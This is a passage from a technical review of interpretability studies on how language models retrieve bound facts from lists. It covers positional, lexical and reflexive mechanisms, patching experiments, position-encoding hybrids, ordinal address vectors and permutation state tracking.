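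To fit the weights, the researchers ran 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ in a list of twenty, and averaged the model's probabilities for each combination. They fitted the formula to 70% of these averages and kept the rest for validation and testing. Their measure, Jensen–Shannon similarity, is 1 when two distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap at all. The results for Gemma 2 2B on the music task were:

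| Version of the formula | Answer first in group | Answer in middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with position as a single peak | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Bell curve for position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Single peak for position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

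The full formula averages 0.95. A single peak for position averages 0.44, slightly worse than a uniform guess (0.5), because it gives no weight to nearby positions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the single peak does about as well as a uniform guess.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the single peak to represent the prevailing view that models retrieve items by position. This is a harsh version of the view because it treats the position signal as exact. With a bell curve instead, position alone averages about 0.76, so much of the improvement over 0.44 comes from allowing the signal to be imprecise. The remaining gain, from 0.76 to 0.95, requires the other two mechanisms.

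The similarity of 0.95 also describes averages over many patched runs, not the share of individual answers that the formula predicts. The researchers fitted the formula to runs in which the three mechanisms pointed to different groups.

### A pointer or the answer itself

In the four-pair example, a patch that produces "pie" could have moved either the reflexive pointer or the finished answer.

The researchers distinguished these possibilities by changing Ann's food in the counterfactual prompt to "cod", a word that doesn't occur in the original prompt. A finished answer should still make the model say "cod", whereas a pointer would have no target in the original prompt.

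The model did not answer "cod" when patched at the usual layer, but it did when patched one layer later. The later result suggests that the model does not generally suppress words missing from its prompt, since it should then have suppressed "cod" at both layers.

The failure at the earlier layer is not very surprising, because the researchers chose that layer as the last one at which a patch does not transfer a finished answer. But "pie" often succeeds at the same layer where "cod" fails, so the two experiments together imply that the vector contains something that selects a particular word but works only if that word is in the list.

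Blocking attention from the last token to the target word gave the same result. At the usual layer, the block stopped the pointer from working. One layer later it had no effect, because the answer had already reached the last token.

### Filler text and the "lost" middle

Real texts rarely list twenty facts in a row, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups of the box task, with up to 500 tokens in each gap. In Gemma 2 2B, the mixture of mechanisms hardly changed at first, even when the text became ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and more answers fell at or near the patched position. At about 10,000 tokens, almost no position information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first group, while more remained for the second half.

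The researchers suggest that this might explain a weakness that *Lost in the Middle* (2023) made well known. In that paper, Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models 10, 20 or 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question. Accuracy was usually highest when that document came first or last. In the worst cases, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored below the 56.1% it achieved without any documents.

In a second task from the same study, which was closer to the binding lists, models had to return the value stored under a key in a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers. Several models were least accurate when the pair was in the middle of the list, though Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect throughout. Putting the key before the list as well as after it made performance nearly perfect. This may be because the causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the key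 comes first, the model can detect the match while reading the list and doesn't have to find the pair afterwards.

The link between the two findings is still a hypothesis. The patches show which item a copied vector selects, but not whether an unpatched model makes its mistakes in the same places. The two patterns also differ somewhat. At 10,000 tokens the blur covered most of the first half of the list, whereas Liu and colleagues found the lowest accuracy around the middle.

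Other explanations trace the bias to the model's architecture or training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) shows mathematically that a transformer favours both ends of its input before any training. Under the causal mask, early tokens have the most routes by which to influence the output, and residual connections preserve the last token's own contribution. Tokens in the middle have neither advantage. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), a later paper with the same main title as Liu and colleagues' study, attributes the bias to training. Training on tasks that required recall over a long text favoured the beginning, training on tasks that relied on recent text favoured the end, and training on both produced the U shape. These explanations can all be right, because a bias present from the start or learned from the data could prevent a model from forming precise position signals in the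 middle.

The problem is smaller in newer models, but it remains. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, moved a school mathematics problem from the end of a long text to the middle. When the filler was 64,000 tokens of solved problems, the move changed accuracy by at most 6 percentage points in three of four newer models, but lowered it by 32 points in MiMo-V2.5-Pro. When the filler was unsolved problems, all four models lost between 16 and 56 points, depending on the model and the length of the text.

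This task requires reasoning as well as retrieval, but the errors suggest that models fail partly at retrieval. In five mostly older models, 76% of wrong answers to problems in the middle matched a filler problem's answer, compared with 22% for problems at the end. If a blurred position signal is responsible, the matching answers should come mainly from neighbouring problems.

### Models that vary their position encoding

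All nine models in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' study apply the same form of RoPE in every layer. Many newer models don't. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, used the same patching method on 22 models to find out whether the choice of position encoding affects the mixture. They counted the answers that each mechanism predicted and calculated a positional ratio,

$$r_{pos} = \frac{P}{L+R},$$

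where $P$, $L$ and $R$ are the numbers of positional, lexical and reflexive answers. A ratio of 1 means that position accounted for as many answers as the other two together. Each model read lists of twenty groups in 29 versions of the ten tasks, with 1,000 samples of each.

| Models | Position encoding | Positional ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (four sizes) | Same RoPE in every layer | 0.82–1.85 |
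| Llama 3.1 (two) | Same RoPE in every layer | 0.59–1.05 |
| Gemma 2 (three) | Same RoPE in every layer | 0.65–0.98 |
| Qwen3 (four) | Same RoPE in every layer | 0.72–0.92 |
| Command R7B | RoPE in local layers, none in global layers | 0.53 |
| SmolLM3 3B | No encoding in a quarter of the layers | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 (three) | Slower rotation in global layers | 0.34–0.48 |
| Gemma 4 (four) | Partial RoPE in global layers | 0.28–0.38 |

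The ratio was at least 0.59 in all thirteen models with uniform RoPE and at most 0.53 in all nine hybrids. Position was the most common of the three mechanisms in every uniform model and in none of the hybrids.

The separation holds for the tasks taken together but not for every task. In Gemma 4 12B, the patch had no effect in 40% of cases. The ratio leaves out answers that none of the mechanisms predicted, which made up 6.5% to 43% of the total. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that such answers cluster near the patched position, so many may be positional near misses.

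Counting all of them as positional gives an upper limit. SmolLM3's ratio would then rise to 1.56, above the 1.27 for Llama 3.1 8B, and Command R7B would be about level with Llama. The seven Gemma hybrids would still fall below every uniform model. The evidence for a shift is therefore strongest in the Gemma family and weaker in the two hybrids that remove position encoding from some layers altogether.

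### Three models that differ in one respect

The 22 models also differ in size, training data and much else, so the survey can't show that position encoding caused the shift. Enouen and Galhotra therefore turned to three models that Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, had trained on the same mixture of data with 665 million parameters each:

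- The baseline has global attention and RoPE in every layer.
- The sliding-window model alternates global layers with local layers, in which each token attends only to the most recent 128 tokens. It keeps RoPE in both.
- The mixed model has the same alternating layers but no position encoding in the global ones.

Enouen and Galhotra ran 10,000 patches on each model on the twenty-box task. They also trained linear probes to read a box's ordinal position from the token for its letter. The table shows the results for models trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens.

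| Model | Positional answers | Lexical answers | Unexplained | Positional ratio | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 17.6% | 56.6% | 24.1% | 0.30 | 94.8% |
| Sliding-window | 19.4% | 46.6% | 31.9% | 0.40 | 91.6% |
| Mixed | 10.0% | 68.6% | 20.0% | 0.14 | 82.7% |

After further training on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, the ratio was 0.26 for the baseline, 0.27 with sliding windows alone, and 0.13 when position encoding was also removed from the global layers. This last model would still have the lowest ratio if all the unexplained answers counted as positional. At 16,000 tokens, its ratio would then be 0.43, compared with 0.72 for the baseline and 1.05 with sliding windows alone.

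Even the baseline has a lower ratio than most hybrids in the survey, because the box task favours lexical retrieval. Ratios from different tasks are therefore not comparable.

The probe results suggest a reason for the shift. Ordering IDs were harder to read from the mixed model, although a second probe could identify the object in each box about 99% of the time in all three models. Enouen and Galhotra propose that a model has trouble learning consistent ordering IDs when the layers with position encoding cover only a short stretch of text and the layers that cover the whole text have none. The model then relies more on content, which it still represents well.

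This explanation has to concern training more than the test, because the whole list is about 140 tokens long, at about seven tokens per box, and a single 128-token window covers most of it. The probe results alone can't explain the mixture either, since the sliding-window model had a higher positional ratio than the baseline even though its ordering IDs were slightly less readable. Enouen and Galhotra suggest varying the window size. The shift should get stronger as windows get smaller relative to the text.

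Removing position encoding from attention does not always lower the ratio. Granite 4.0-H 1B has no position encoding in its attention layers, but it also has recurrent layers, which process text in order. Its ratio was 0.60, just above that of the lowest uniform model. The recurrent layers may supply the information about order, but nearly half of the model's answers fell outside the three mechanisms, so it may also retrieve items in some other way.

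### Which retrieval tasks gain and which suffer

Models like the mixed one tend to score higher on benchmarks for long texts. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to retrieval learned by the global layers. When they limited those layers to about 2,000 tokens, predictions that depended on distant text became much worse, but limiting the other layers made little difference. Small windows exclude more of the useful context, so training puts more pressure on the global layers to learn retrieval.

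Enouen and Galhotra retested the three models on RULER, a set of thirteen long-text tasks, and found uneven gains. They also wrote a task in which a long text contains four keys, each four words long, and the model has to return the value for one of them. The scores below are for texts of 16,000 tokens.

| Task | Baseline | Sliding-window | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All RULER tasks | 47.1 | 47.2 | 58.3 |
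| Return all values for one key | 35.0 | 44.0 | 80.8 |
| Return the values for several keys | 35.0 | 38.4 | 85.7 |
| Answer questions from documents | 38.7 | 36.7 | 43.4 |
| Choose one of four keys with no words in common | 97.0 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
| Choose one of four keys with two words in common | 84.6 | 75.4 | 57.4 |

The mixed model was far better at collecting several pieces of relevant information, but worse at picking one key from several similar ones. Enouen and Galhotra attribute both results to its greater reliance on content. Searching by content can find everything relevant, but similar keys are harder to tell apart.

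That account fits the scores, but they did not patch the models on the new task. Two results also complicate the account. The sliding-window model did worse than the baseline with similar keys too, though its mixture had not shifted towards content. On longer texts, about half of the sliding-window model's wrong answers contained none of the four values, which suggests a different kind of failure. The mixed model's wrong answers were mostly values belonging to the wrong key, but so were the baseline's.

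It is also unclear why retrieval by position should help with similar keys. To retrieve "the third value", a model must first identify the key in the question as the third one in the text, which also requires distinguishing the keys. Position might still help after that step, because the third value has a distinct position even when its key resembles the others.

Removing more position encoding does not always improve a model. In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, Liu, He and Qiu (2026) trained models in which some attention heads used RoPE and others had no position encoding. In most cases, three RoPE heads for each head without encoding worked best, both on texts within the training length and on longer ones. In their analysis, the heads without encoding roughly search the whole text, and the RoPE heads, which have a position bias, reduce the noise.

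### Training data also changes the mixture

A model's reliance on position can change even when its architecture stays the same. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on lists of up to eight coloured shapes, each linked to an item. Given a colour, the model had to find the shape and then its item. When trained only on text, it learned the task perfectly, but its accuracy was only 37.2% on lists of more than eight shapes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' patching method showed that this model relied almost entirely on position.

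The researchers then trained the same model on images of the shapes, followed by a mixture of images and text. The model now retrieved mostly by content, even on text, and its accuracy on the longer lists rose to 69.5%. They explain that objects in an image have no fixed order, so a positional shortcut stops working. Image encoders also produce many tokens, which might have helped the model with longer inputs. Adding meaningless tokens to the text-only training raised accuracy to just 57.5%, so longer inputs account for only part of the gain.

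Released models show a smaller change in the same direction. In Qwen3, content-based answers outnumbered positional ones by 1.8 to 1, compared with 2.5 to 1 in the version that also accepts images. The differences for Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 were about 0.1 or less.

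## Facts found by their order of mention

When a model answers a question about a list, its state at the last token may encode an item's position, such as "the second one". If so, the part of the state that encodes "the second one" should be the same for every list, whatever the list describes. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) tested this by measuring that part on one set of lists and adding it to the model's state while the model processed others.

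The lists contain short facts such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", and are followed by a question about one person. The main models were the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, called Qwen, Gemma and Llama below. Zhou worked at the last token of the prompt, in one middle or late layer per model, whereas Dai and colleagues had edited ordering IDs at the token for a box.

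### The ordinal vector

Let $h(C,p)$ be the last token's state when the model has read list $C$ and a question about fact number $p$. If the list stays the same and the question moves to fact $p'$, the difference between the two states contains only what depends on the question. Zhou averaged this difference over many lists:

$$v^{p\to p'} = \mathbb{E}_C\big[h(C,p') - h(C,p)\big].$$

This average is the ordinal vector. Every person and every food appeared equally often at each position in the list, so information specific to a particular name or food should largely cancel out.

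Zhou's ordinal addressing hypothesis says that the state has a simple structure:

$$h(C,q) = c_C + a_{p(q)} + \varepsilon .$$

- $c_C$ is the context offset, which is the same for all questions about one list.
- $a_{p(q)}$ is the fact address. It depends only on the place $p(q)$ of the fact that question $q$ is about, and it is the same for all lists.
- $\varepsilon$ is an error term, which should be small.

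The hypothesis adds that later layers turn $c_C + a_p$ into the content of fact $p$ in list $C$.

Subtracting the states for two questions about the same list removes the offset and leaves $a_{p'} - a_p$, apart from error. This difference doesn't depend on the names, so it should be the same for new ones. Swapping the two facts without changing the questions reverses the difference, from $a_2 - a_1$ to $a_1 - a_2$. If the state encoded the person's name instead of the fact's position, the swap would have no effect.

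Zhou checked both predictions on lists of two facts using cosines, which are 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With 64 new pairs of names, the average cosine between the change and the ordinal vector was 0.93 in Qwen, 0.88 in Gemma and 0.92 in Llama. The average cosine between the vectors for the two orders was −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85, respectively. The signs were the same in eleven other models, though the reversal was much weaker in the base version of Gemma 3 4B (−0.44).

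### How much the address leaves out

The fit is worse with four facts. Zhou computed an average state for each place in the list, then measured how much of the variation between questions these averages explained in lists with other names. They explained 66% in Qwen, 29% in Gemma and 49% in Llama, so in Gemma and Llama the "small" error term accounts for at least as much of the variation as the address.

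When Zhou kept the same four people and foods and only rearranged them, accounting for the named person explained at most 10 more percentage points of the variation. In Gemma, the requested food alone explained 43% of the variation, compared with 22% for the place. Gemma had apparently begun to retrieve the answer by that layer, which partly explains its low figure for place. Much of the remaining variation is unexplained in all three models.

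Variance is also an imperfect guide to what a model uses, because a component that accounts for little variance can still determine the answer. The low figures therefore don't refute the hypothesis, and the small contribution of names doesn't show that the model doesn't use them. Testing whether the model uses a component requires intervening on it.

### Moving the answer in a new list

Zhou used four facts because, with only two, any edit that stops the model from giving the right answer is likely to make it give the other one. If a list begins with Petra's buckwheat and Freya's amaranth, adding $v^{1\to2}$ to the last token of a question about Petra should make the model answer "amaranth". The table shows how often such edits produced the full predicted answer.

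| Edit to the last token | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the ordinal vector | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Add a random vector of equal length | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Insert the same list's state for the other question | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |

The last row gives a ceiling for the effect, because it uses the state that the model itself computes for the other question. The ordinal vector achieves most of that effect in Qwen, just over half in Gemma and about two fifths in Llama.

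The vector depends on the facts in the prompt, not only on the question. A difference computed without any facts never produced the predicted answer, and one computed from a bare list of the names did so in at most 3.9% of cases. The vector also carries over to other topics. Once rescaled, the vector from "eats" lists came within five percentage points of vectors measured on lists about pets, cities, jobs, instruments or sports. It also worked in short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences between the facts, though less often (44.5%, 42.4% and 14.0%).

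Llama's low score seems specific to this model, not the whole family. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B reached 51.5%, while Qwen3-8B reached only 34.6%. The score also doesn't measure how much a model relies on order. In Enouen and Galhotra's survey of twenty-group lists, Gemma 3 models relied on position less than Llama 3.1 models did, yet here the ordinal vector moves Gemma's answers more often.

Zhou also copied the last token's whole state from a counterfactual run into the original run. The counterfactual prompt had a list with other names and foods and a question about a different place in the list. The model then gave the food at that place in the original list in 80.9%, 72.0% and 51.3% of cases. When both questions concerned the same place, the model gave that food in only 1.7%, 13.9% and 6.1%. On the same prompts, the ordinal vector, which is an averaged difference, succeeded in 55.5%, 44.3%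 and 25.8%, so a whole state transfers order between lists considerably better.

### Does the model also use the name?

Zhou concludes that models represent the queried fact by its order of mention and not by the name in the question. The whole-state copies can't support the claim about names, because Freya isn't in the original list. If the copied state contained "find Freya", nothing in that list would match.

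Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models rely on position alone when the name is missing, even though lexical retrieval has a clear effect when the name is present. Zhou's copies always lack the name, so they show that order is often enough to find a fact without it.

Adding the ordinal vector tests order information against name-based signals more fairly than copying the whole state does. The edited state still holds whatever the original question wrote there, possibly including a pointer to Petra or to her buckwheat, and the later layers can still read "Petra" in the question. In Qwen, the answer usually follows the added order information anyway. Where it doesn't, name-based signals may be the reason. That would also explain why whole-state copies work better, since they remove the competing signals from the last token. But an averaged vector is bound to be imprecise, which would also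 make it less effective than a whole-state copy, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

A list of only four facts also favours retrieval by order, since position becomes less reliable in the middle of longer lists. Zhou accepts that models also use lexical and reflexive retrieval on long lists. A more direct comparison would copy whole states between lists that contain the same people in different positions, so that retrieval by name and retrieval by position would give different foods.

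### The third name in the second fact

In most lists, the second fact also contains the second name. Zhou separated the order of facts from the order of names with lists that begin "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear" and continue with Dave's plum and Emma's fig. Carol is the third person mentioned but appears in the second fact.

Zhou computed the average state for each place from ordinary lists with one person per fact. When the fact and the name had different places in their orders, the state was closer to the average for the fact's place than for the name's place in 99.2% of cases in Qwen and 96.2% in both Gemma and Llama.

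The intervention gives stronger evidence. Suppose the question is about Carol and the aim is to move the answer to place 4. If the model counts facts, the state contains $a_2$, and adding $a_4 - a_2$ gives $a_4$, which leads to "fig". If it counts names, the state contains the address for the third name, and adding $v^{3\to4}$ should lead to the fourth name, Dave, and the answer "plum". In the three models, vectors chosen by the order of facts produced the predicted food in 65.3%, 34.0% and 12.1% of cases. Vectors chosen by the order of names never did, and mostly left the original answer in place.

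This rules out a count of people, but the model could still be numbering the possible answers rather than the facts. Each fact contains exactly one food, so Carol's pear is both the second food and the content of the second fact. Numbering the answers would fit the lookback account, in which the last token ends up with the ordering ID of the drink, not of the character. A list beginning "Alice eats the apple and the pear. Bob eats the plum" would help distinguish these explanations, because Bob's plum is the third food but belongs to the second fact.

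Zhou also separated order from distance. Some lists had one longer fact and others had filler between particular facts, so the third fact in one list could be as far from the question as the second in another. When order and distance predicted different answers, the models chose the fact at the right place in the order more often than the one at the right token distance, by 72.1 percentage points in Qwen, 58.9 in Gemma and 28.4 in Llama. This is a stronger control than putting filler before the whole list.

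### One count or a grid

Dai and colleagues used short stories with several facts about each entity, and found a grid with one direction for the entity and another for the relation. Zhou's hypothesis has only one count. The two can be compared on a list of four facts: Alice eats an apple and then carries a pear, and Bob eats a plum and then carries a peach.

On a regular grid, changing the person and changing the relation are independent moves, so their vectors should add up to the vector for changing both. With a single count, the person change is $a_3 - a_1$, the relation change is $a_2 - a_1$, and the joint change is $a_4 - a_1$. The first two add up to the third only if $a_4 - a_3 = a_2 - a_1$, which a single count doesn't guarantee.

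The joint vector produced the predicted answer in 68.5%, 57.1% and 26.0% of cases, compared with 43.8%, 44.0% and 18.8% for the sum. This partly supports a single count, but the sum still pointed in nearly the same direction as the joint vector (cosines of 0.86 to 0.89), and the difference between them only moderately matched the difference predicted from the fact addresses (0.38 to 0.47).

Shuffling the four facts gives clearer evidence. Zhou tried two new orders, and Alice still came before Bob in one of them. If the model arranged the facts in a grid with a fixed direction from the first person to the second, the old vector for changing the person should still have worked in that order, and so in up to half of all cases. In Qwen, it succeeded in 9.0% of cases, while the vector for the facts' new positions succeeded in 69.7%.

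A fact's place in the list can't be all the model uses to find the answer, however, because "Whom does Carol love?" and "Who loves David?" concern the same fact but have different answers. On lists of such facts, the fact's place and the requested role together explained 82%, 65% and 70% of the variation, so the last token seems to carry something like "second fact, person loved".

### Later addresses crowd together

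The three dimensions that contain the differences between the four addresses also held 69%, 33% and 52% of the squared length of changes measured on new lists. This is close to the most that any three dimensions could hold (70%, 41% and 60%), while three random dimensions held 0.1%. The number three is not itself a finding, because the differences between four addresses always fit into three dimensions, as they did for Chinchilla's four option letters. The vector from fact 1 to fact 2 plus the vector from fact 2 to fact 3 nearly equals the vector from fact 1 to fact 3.

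In longer lists, the addresses of successive facts get closer together. With eight facts, the distance between the last two addresses was 0.44 times the distance between the first two in Qwen, 0.13 times in Gemma and 0.25 times in Llama. If later layers pick the address nearest to a noisy state, this crowding should cause errors. The state crosses the midpoint between the correct address and its nearest neighbour about 2% of the time when the two are four standard deviations of noise apart, and about 16% of the time when they are two apart.

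In Qwen, the ordinal vector's success rate fell from 75.6% with four facts to 33.7% with eight. The rate was highest for the first fact, at 82% to 95% depending on list length, and fell towards the middle. Within each model, the distance to the nearest neighbouring address accounted for 82% of the variation in success rate.

Removing later facts barely changed the earlier addresses, and the spacing depended on the count from the start of the list, not from the end. This would make sense if the last token copies the address from the fact's own tokens, because the causal mask prevents later facts from affecting those tokens.

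Crowding offers a geometric reason for the blur in the middle of long lists, but it doesn't explain the recovery at the end. Success rose slightly at the last fact in eight of the nine combinations of model and list length, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a sharp position signal there. If the links keep shrinking, the last fact should be among the hardest to reach, although its address does have the advantage of neighbours on only one side.

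Zhou compares the advantage of the first fact to human memory for lists. A simpler explanation may be that these models read in one direction. The later of the two papers called *Lost in the Middle* trained models to recall whole lists. A recurrent network that read and wrote in order usually began with the first item, while T5, whose encoder attends in both directions, was about equally likely to begin anywhere. Recalling a list is a different task from answering a question about one fact, but the result suggests that the advantage can arise without human-like memory.

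### From name to place to answer

The fact address exists only in some of the model's layers. In the first layer, the person named in the question explained at least 93% of the variation between questions about the same set of people. The fact's place explained the most variation in the middle layers, and the requested food explained the most in later layers.

In Gemma, the last change was abrupt. The ordinal vector produced the predicted answer in 44.3% of cases at layer 22 and in none at layer 23. By layer 23, copying a whole state made the answer begin with the first token of the counterfactual food 67% of the time. In one example, the original question was about apple crumble, the second food in the original list was pear tart, and the counterfactual answer was baked trout. Copying the state at layer 22 gave "pear tart", and copying it at layer 33 gave "baked apple crumble". At layer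 33, the copied state supplied the first word, and the model took the rest from the original list.

Llama also has a stage between the two, from layer 17 to 21. Copying the whole state there still moved the answer to the right place in 30% to 36% of cases, but the ordinal vector almost never did. The state still encoded the place, though no longer as a difference shared by all lists.

### When order appears in training

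Zhou repeated the tests on ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers published versions from throughout its training. The table gives results for seven of the checkpoints. The third column shows the cosine between the vectors for the two orders of a pair of facts. The interventions and cosines are for layer 16, and the explained variation is for the best layer at each checkpoint.

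| Training tokens | Correct answers | Cosine after reversal | Variation explained by place | Moved by ordinal vector | Moved by random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 1.3% | 0.98 | 0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 17 billion | 24.9% | 0.25 | 29% | 16.3% | 16.0% |
| 42 billion | 50.0% | −0.61 | 52% | 25.1% | 14.6% |
| 210 billion | 67.4% | −0.74 | 74% | 50.1% | 9.3% |
| 839 billion | 86.1% | −0.56 | 62% | 21.7% | 4.6% |
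| 3.9 trillion | 89.2% | −0.59 | 66% | 14.6% | 2.5% |
| Released model | 92.4% | −0.78 | 71% | 33.1% | 1.8% |

At 5 billion tokens, reversing the facts barely affected the change between questions, as expected if the state contains the person's name. By 42 billion, the change reversed with the facts. Zhou describes this as a switch from the name to the order of mention. The switch is in what the last token represents. It doesn't show that the model first retrieved facts by name, because at 5 billion tokens the model could hardly answer the questions.

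Order could also be detected during training before it was of much use. At 17 billion tokens, place in the order explained 29% of the variation in one layer, but the model was no more accurate than guessing among four foods, and the ordinal vector did no better than a random one at layer 16. By 210 billion tokens, the vector had a large effect.

After that, the ordinal vector's effect declined while the model's accuracy kept rising. This was partly because interventions at layer 16 became less effective, since even copying in the model's own state from the other question changed fewer answers there. But at 3.9 trillion tokens, the ordinal vector failed to reach Zhou's threshold, a gain of 10 percentage points, in any layer tested, while whole-state copies still reached it in some layers. A model can therefore answer 89% of the questions correctly without an order signal that transfers well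 as a single averaged vector.

Smaller networks also tend to rely on particular tokens before they learn something more general. In their pattern task, Li and Webb gave each token a fixed role during training and reversed the roles in the test. Networks trained with 100 tokens failed, while those trained with larger vocabularies still applied the rule. Position can be a shortcut too. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) describes a transformer that learned to trace variables through short programs. Early in training, its accuracy jumped from 12% to 56%, largely because it picked the number on the first or second line. That choice depends on order but not on the question, so it would not show up in an ordinal vector, which measures only what changes when the question does.

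## Arrangements that change step by step

The order of facts in a list is fixed once a model has read it. Instructions to rearrange things demand more, because the new arrangement may not appear anywhere in the text. Suppose A, B and C start in places 1, 2 and 3:

1. Swap places 1 and 2, which gives B, A, C.
2. Swap places 2 and 3, which gives B, C, A.
3. Swap places 1 and 2, which gives C, B, A.

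The order of the steps matters. If step 2 came first, the result would be A, C, B.

A permutation is any reordering of a set of items, such as a swap or a rotation. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to follow sequences of 100 permutations of three or five items. Each token stood for one permutation, and the model had to give the current arrangement after every token. Five items make a useful test because many other step-by-step problems, such as simulating a simple machine, can be rewritten as permutations of five items.

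### Four ways to reach the final order

Li and colleagues considered four algorithms that a transformer might use:

- The **sequential** algorithm applies one permutation per layer, as in the worked example.
- The **parallel** algorithm finds the answer in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence. The researchers describe one for three items, which keeps running tallies of swaps and rotations.
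- The **associative** algorithm combines neighbouring permutations before applying them. Steps 2 and 3 above amount to "move the last item to the front", and applying that to B, A, C gives C, B, A.
- The **parity-associative** algorithm first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, then finds the rest of the answer associatively.

In the associative algorithm, each layer doubles the length of the combined stretch. If $a_t$ is the permutation at token $t$, the state of that token after layer $l$ holds

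$$h_{t,l} = a_{t-2^l+1}\cdots a_t ,$$

until the stretch reaches the start of the sequence. Seven layers are enough for 100 permutations. A sequential model would need about 100 layers, and the 160-million-parameter Pythia has 12, so it couldn't have solved the full task that way.

Knowing whether an arrangement is odd or even, called its parity, halves the possible answers. Every swap moves the items between an even group (ABC, BCA, CAB) and an odd group (BAC, ACB, CBA), so three swaps starting from ABC must end in the odd group. A rotation of three items equals two swaps, so it counts as even. Parity is easy to compute because it depends only on how many of the permutations are odd, not on their order.

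### Patching a growing prefix

To tell these algorithms apart, Li and colleagues used prompts that differed only in the first permutation. They ran the counterfactual prompt and, at one layer, restored the original run's states for the first token, then for the first two tokens, and so on. For each prefix, they measured normalised recovery, the share of the logit difference that the patch restored.

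This traces how far information about the first permutation has travelled. At the input, that information is entirely in the first token, so restoring that token is enough. Once a later token also contains it, the patch has to include that token too. The table shows this for eight permutations, assuming that the parallel algorithm and the parity calculation each take one layer.

| Algorithm | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 7 |
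|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Parallel | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Associative | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Parity-associative, same parity | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Parity-associative, opposite parity | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Each number is the count of tokens in the shortest prefix that fully restores the original answer. "Same parity" means the two prompts' final arrangements are both odd or both even. When the parities differ, a shorter prefix can restore everything except parity, which produces a band of partial recovery.

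### What the models learned

With both three and five items, some models matched the associative pattern and others matched the parity-associative one. Li and colleagues found no sign of the sequential algorithm or the fully parallel one. Training runs that differed only in the order of the training data could end with different solutions.

Separating the prompts by parity gave the clearest evidence. The required prefix grew exponentially with depth in associative models whether or not the parities matched, but in parity-associative models only when they matched. When the parities differed, parity-associative models showed a roughly parallel pattern of recovery and computed parity around layers 3 to 5.

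Linear probing gave results consistent with the patching. In both kinds of model, the share of arrangements that a probe could decode grew roughly exponentially with depth. In parity-associative models, parity could be decoded at much earlier layers. At about layer 2 of one such model, a probe for three items assigned the right arrangement a probability of about 1/3, as expected if only the three arrangements with the wrong parity were ruled out.

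In some associative models, no linear probe could recover parity at any layer, even though the final states identified the whole arrangement and therefore its parity. The failure shows only that parity didn't lie along a single direction.

The five-item states also had a partly spatial structure. In a parity-associative Pythia model, they formed four clusters by the place of item 1, with places 4 and 5 sharing a cluster.

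Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text tended to learn the associative solution, while those trained from scratch tended to learn the parity-associative one. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two whether or not they were pretrained, and model size made little difference. Training a model to predict parity first pushed it towards the parity-associative solution, even if it was a pretrained Pythia.

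Associative models generally generalized better to new sequence lengths. Their accuracy on parity and on the full arrangement fell below 98% at the same length. Parity-associative models still predicted parity correctly on sequences too long for them to predict the full arrangement. Accuracy dropped steeply at some length for both kinds, so neither had learned a procedure that works at any length.

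Li and colleagues caution that a model using a given algorithm must show the matching pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that the model uses that algorithm. Prefix patching shows where information about the first permutation has gone, but other ways of combining the steps could move it similarly. Attention patterns add some support. Parity-associative models had heads that attended mainly to odd permutations, which associative models lacked. In associative models, the strongest attention links formed a rough tree, as pairwise grouping would produce.

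### Parity without order

On long sequences, some models track only the parity of an arrangement. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained four-layer transformers from scratch on several kinds of permutation. Four items have 24 arrangements, 12 of each parity. After five million training updates, one model could follow only about nine permutations exactly. Further into the sequence, it still got parity right 99.67% of the time, but when it did, it picked the right arrangement only 8.28% of the time, close to the 1 in 12 expected from guessing among arrangements of that parity.

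When sequences were longer than such models can follow exactly, shuffling the earlier permutations hardly changed their predictions. The models were using how often each permutation occurred and almost nothing about the order. Zhang and Li prove that, for sequences of at least three permutations, these counts always determine the parity of the final arrangement and whatever follows from parity, but nothing else. With four items and every permutation equally likely at each step, the best possible accuracy from counts alone approaches 1 in 12 as the sequence gets longer.

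Depth may explain part of the difference from Li and colleagues' models, because pairwise grouping in four layers covers at most 16 permutations. But Zhang and Li saw the same plateau in control runs with GPT-2 and Llama designs, so depth may not be the only obstacle.

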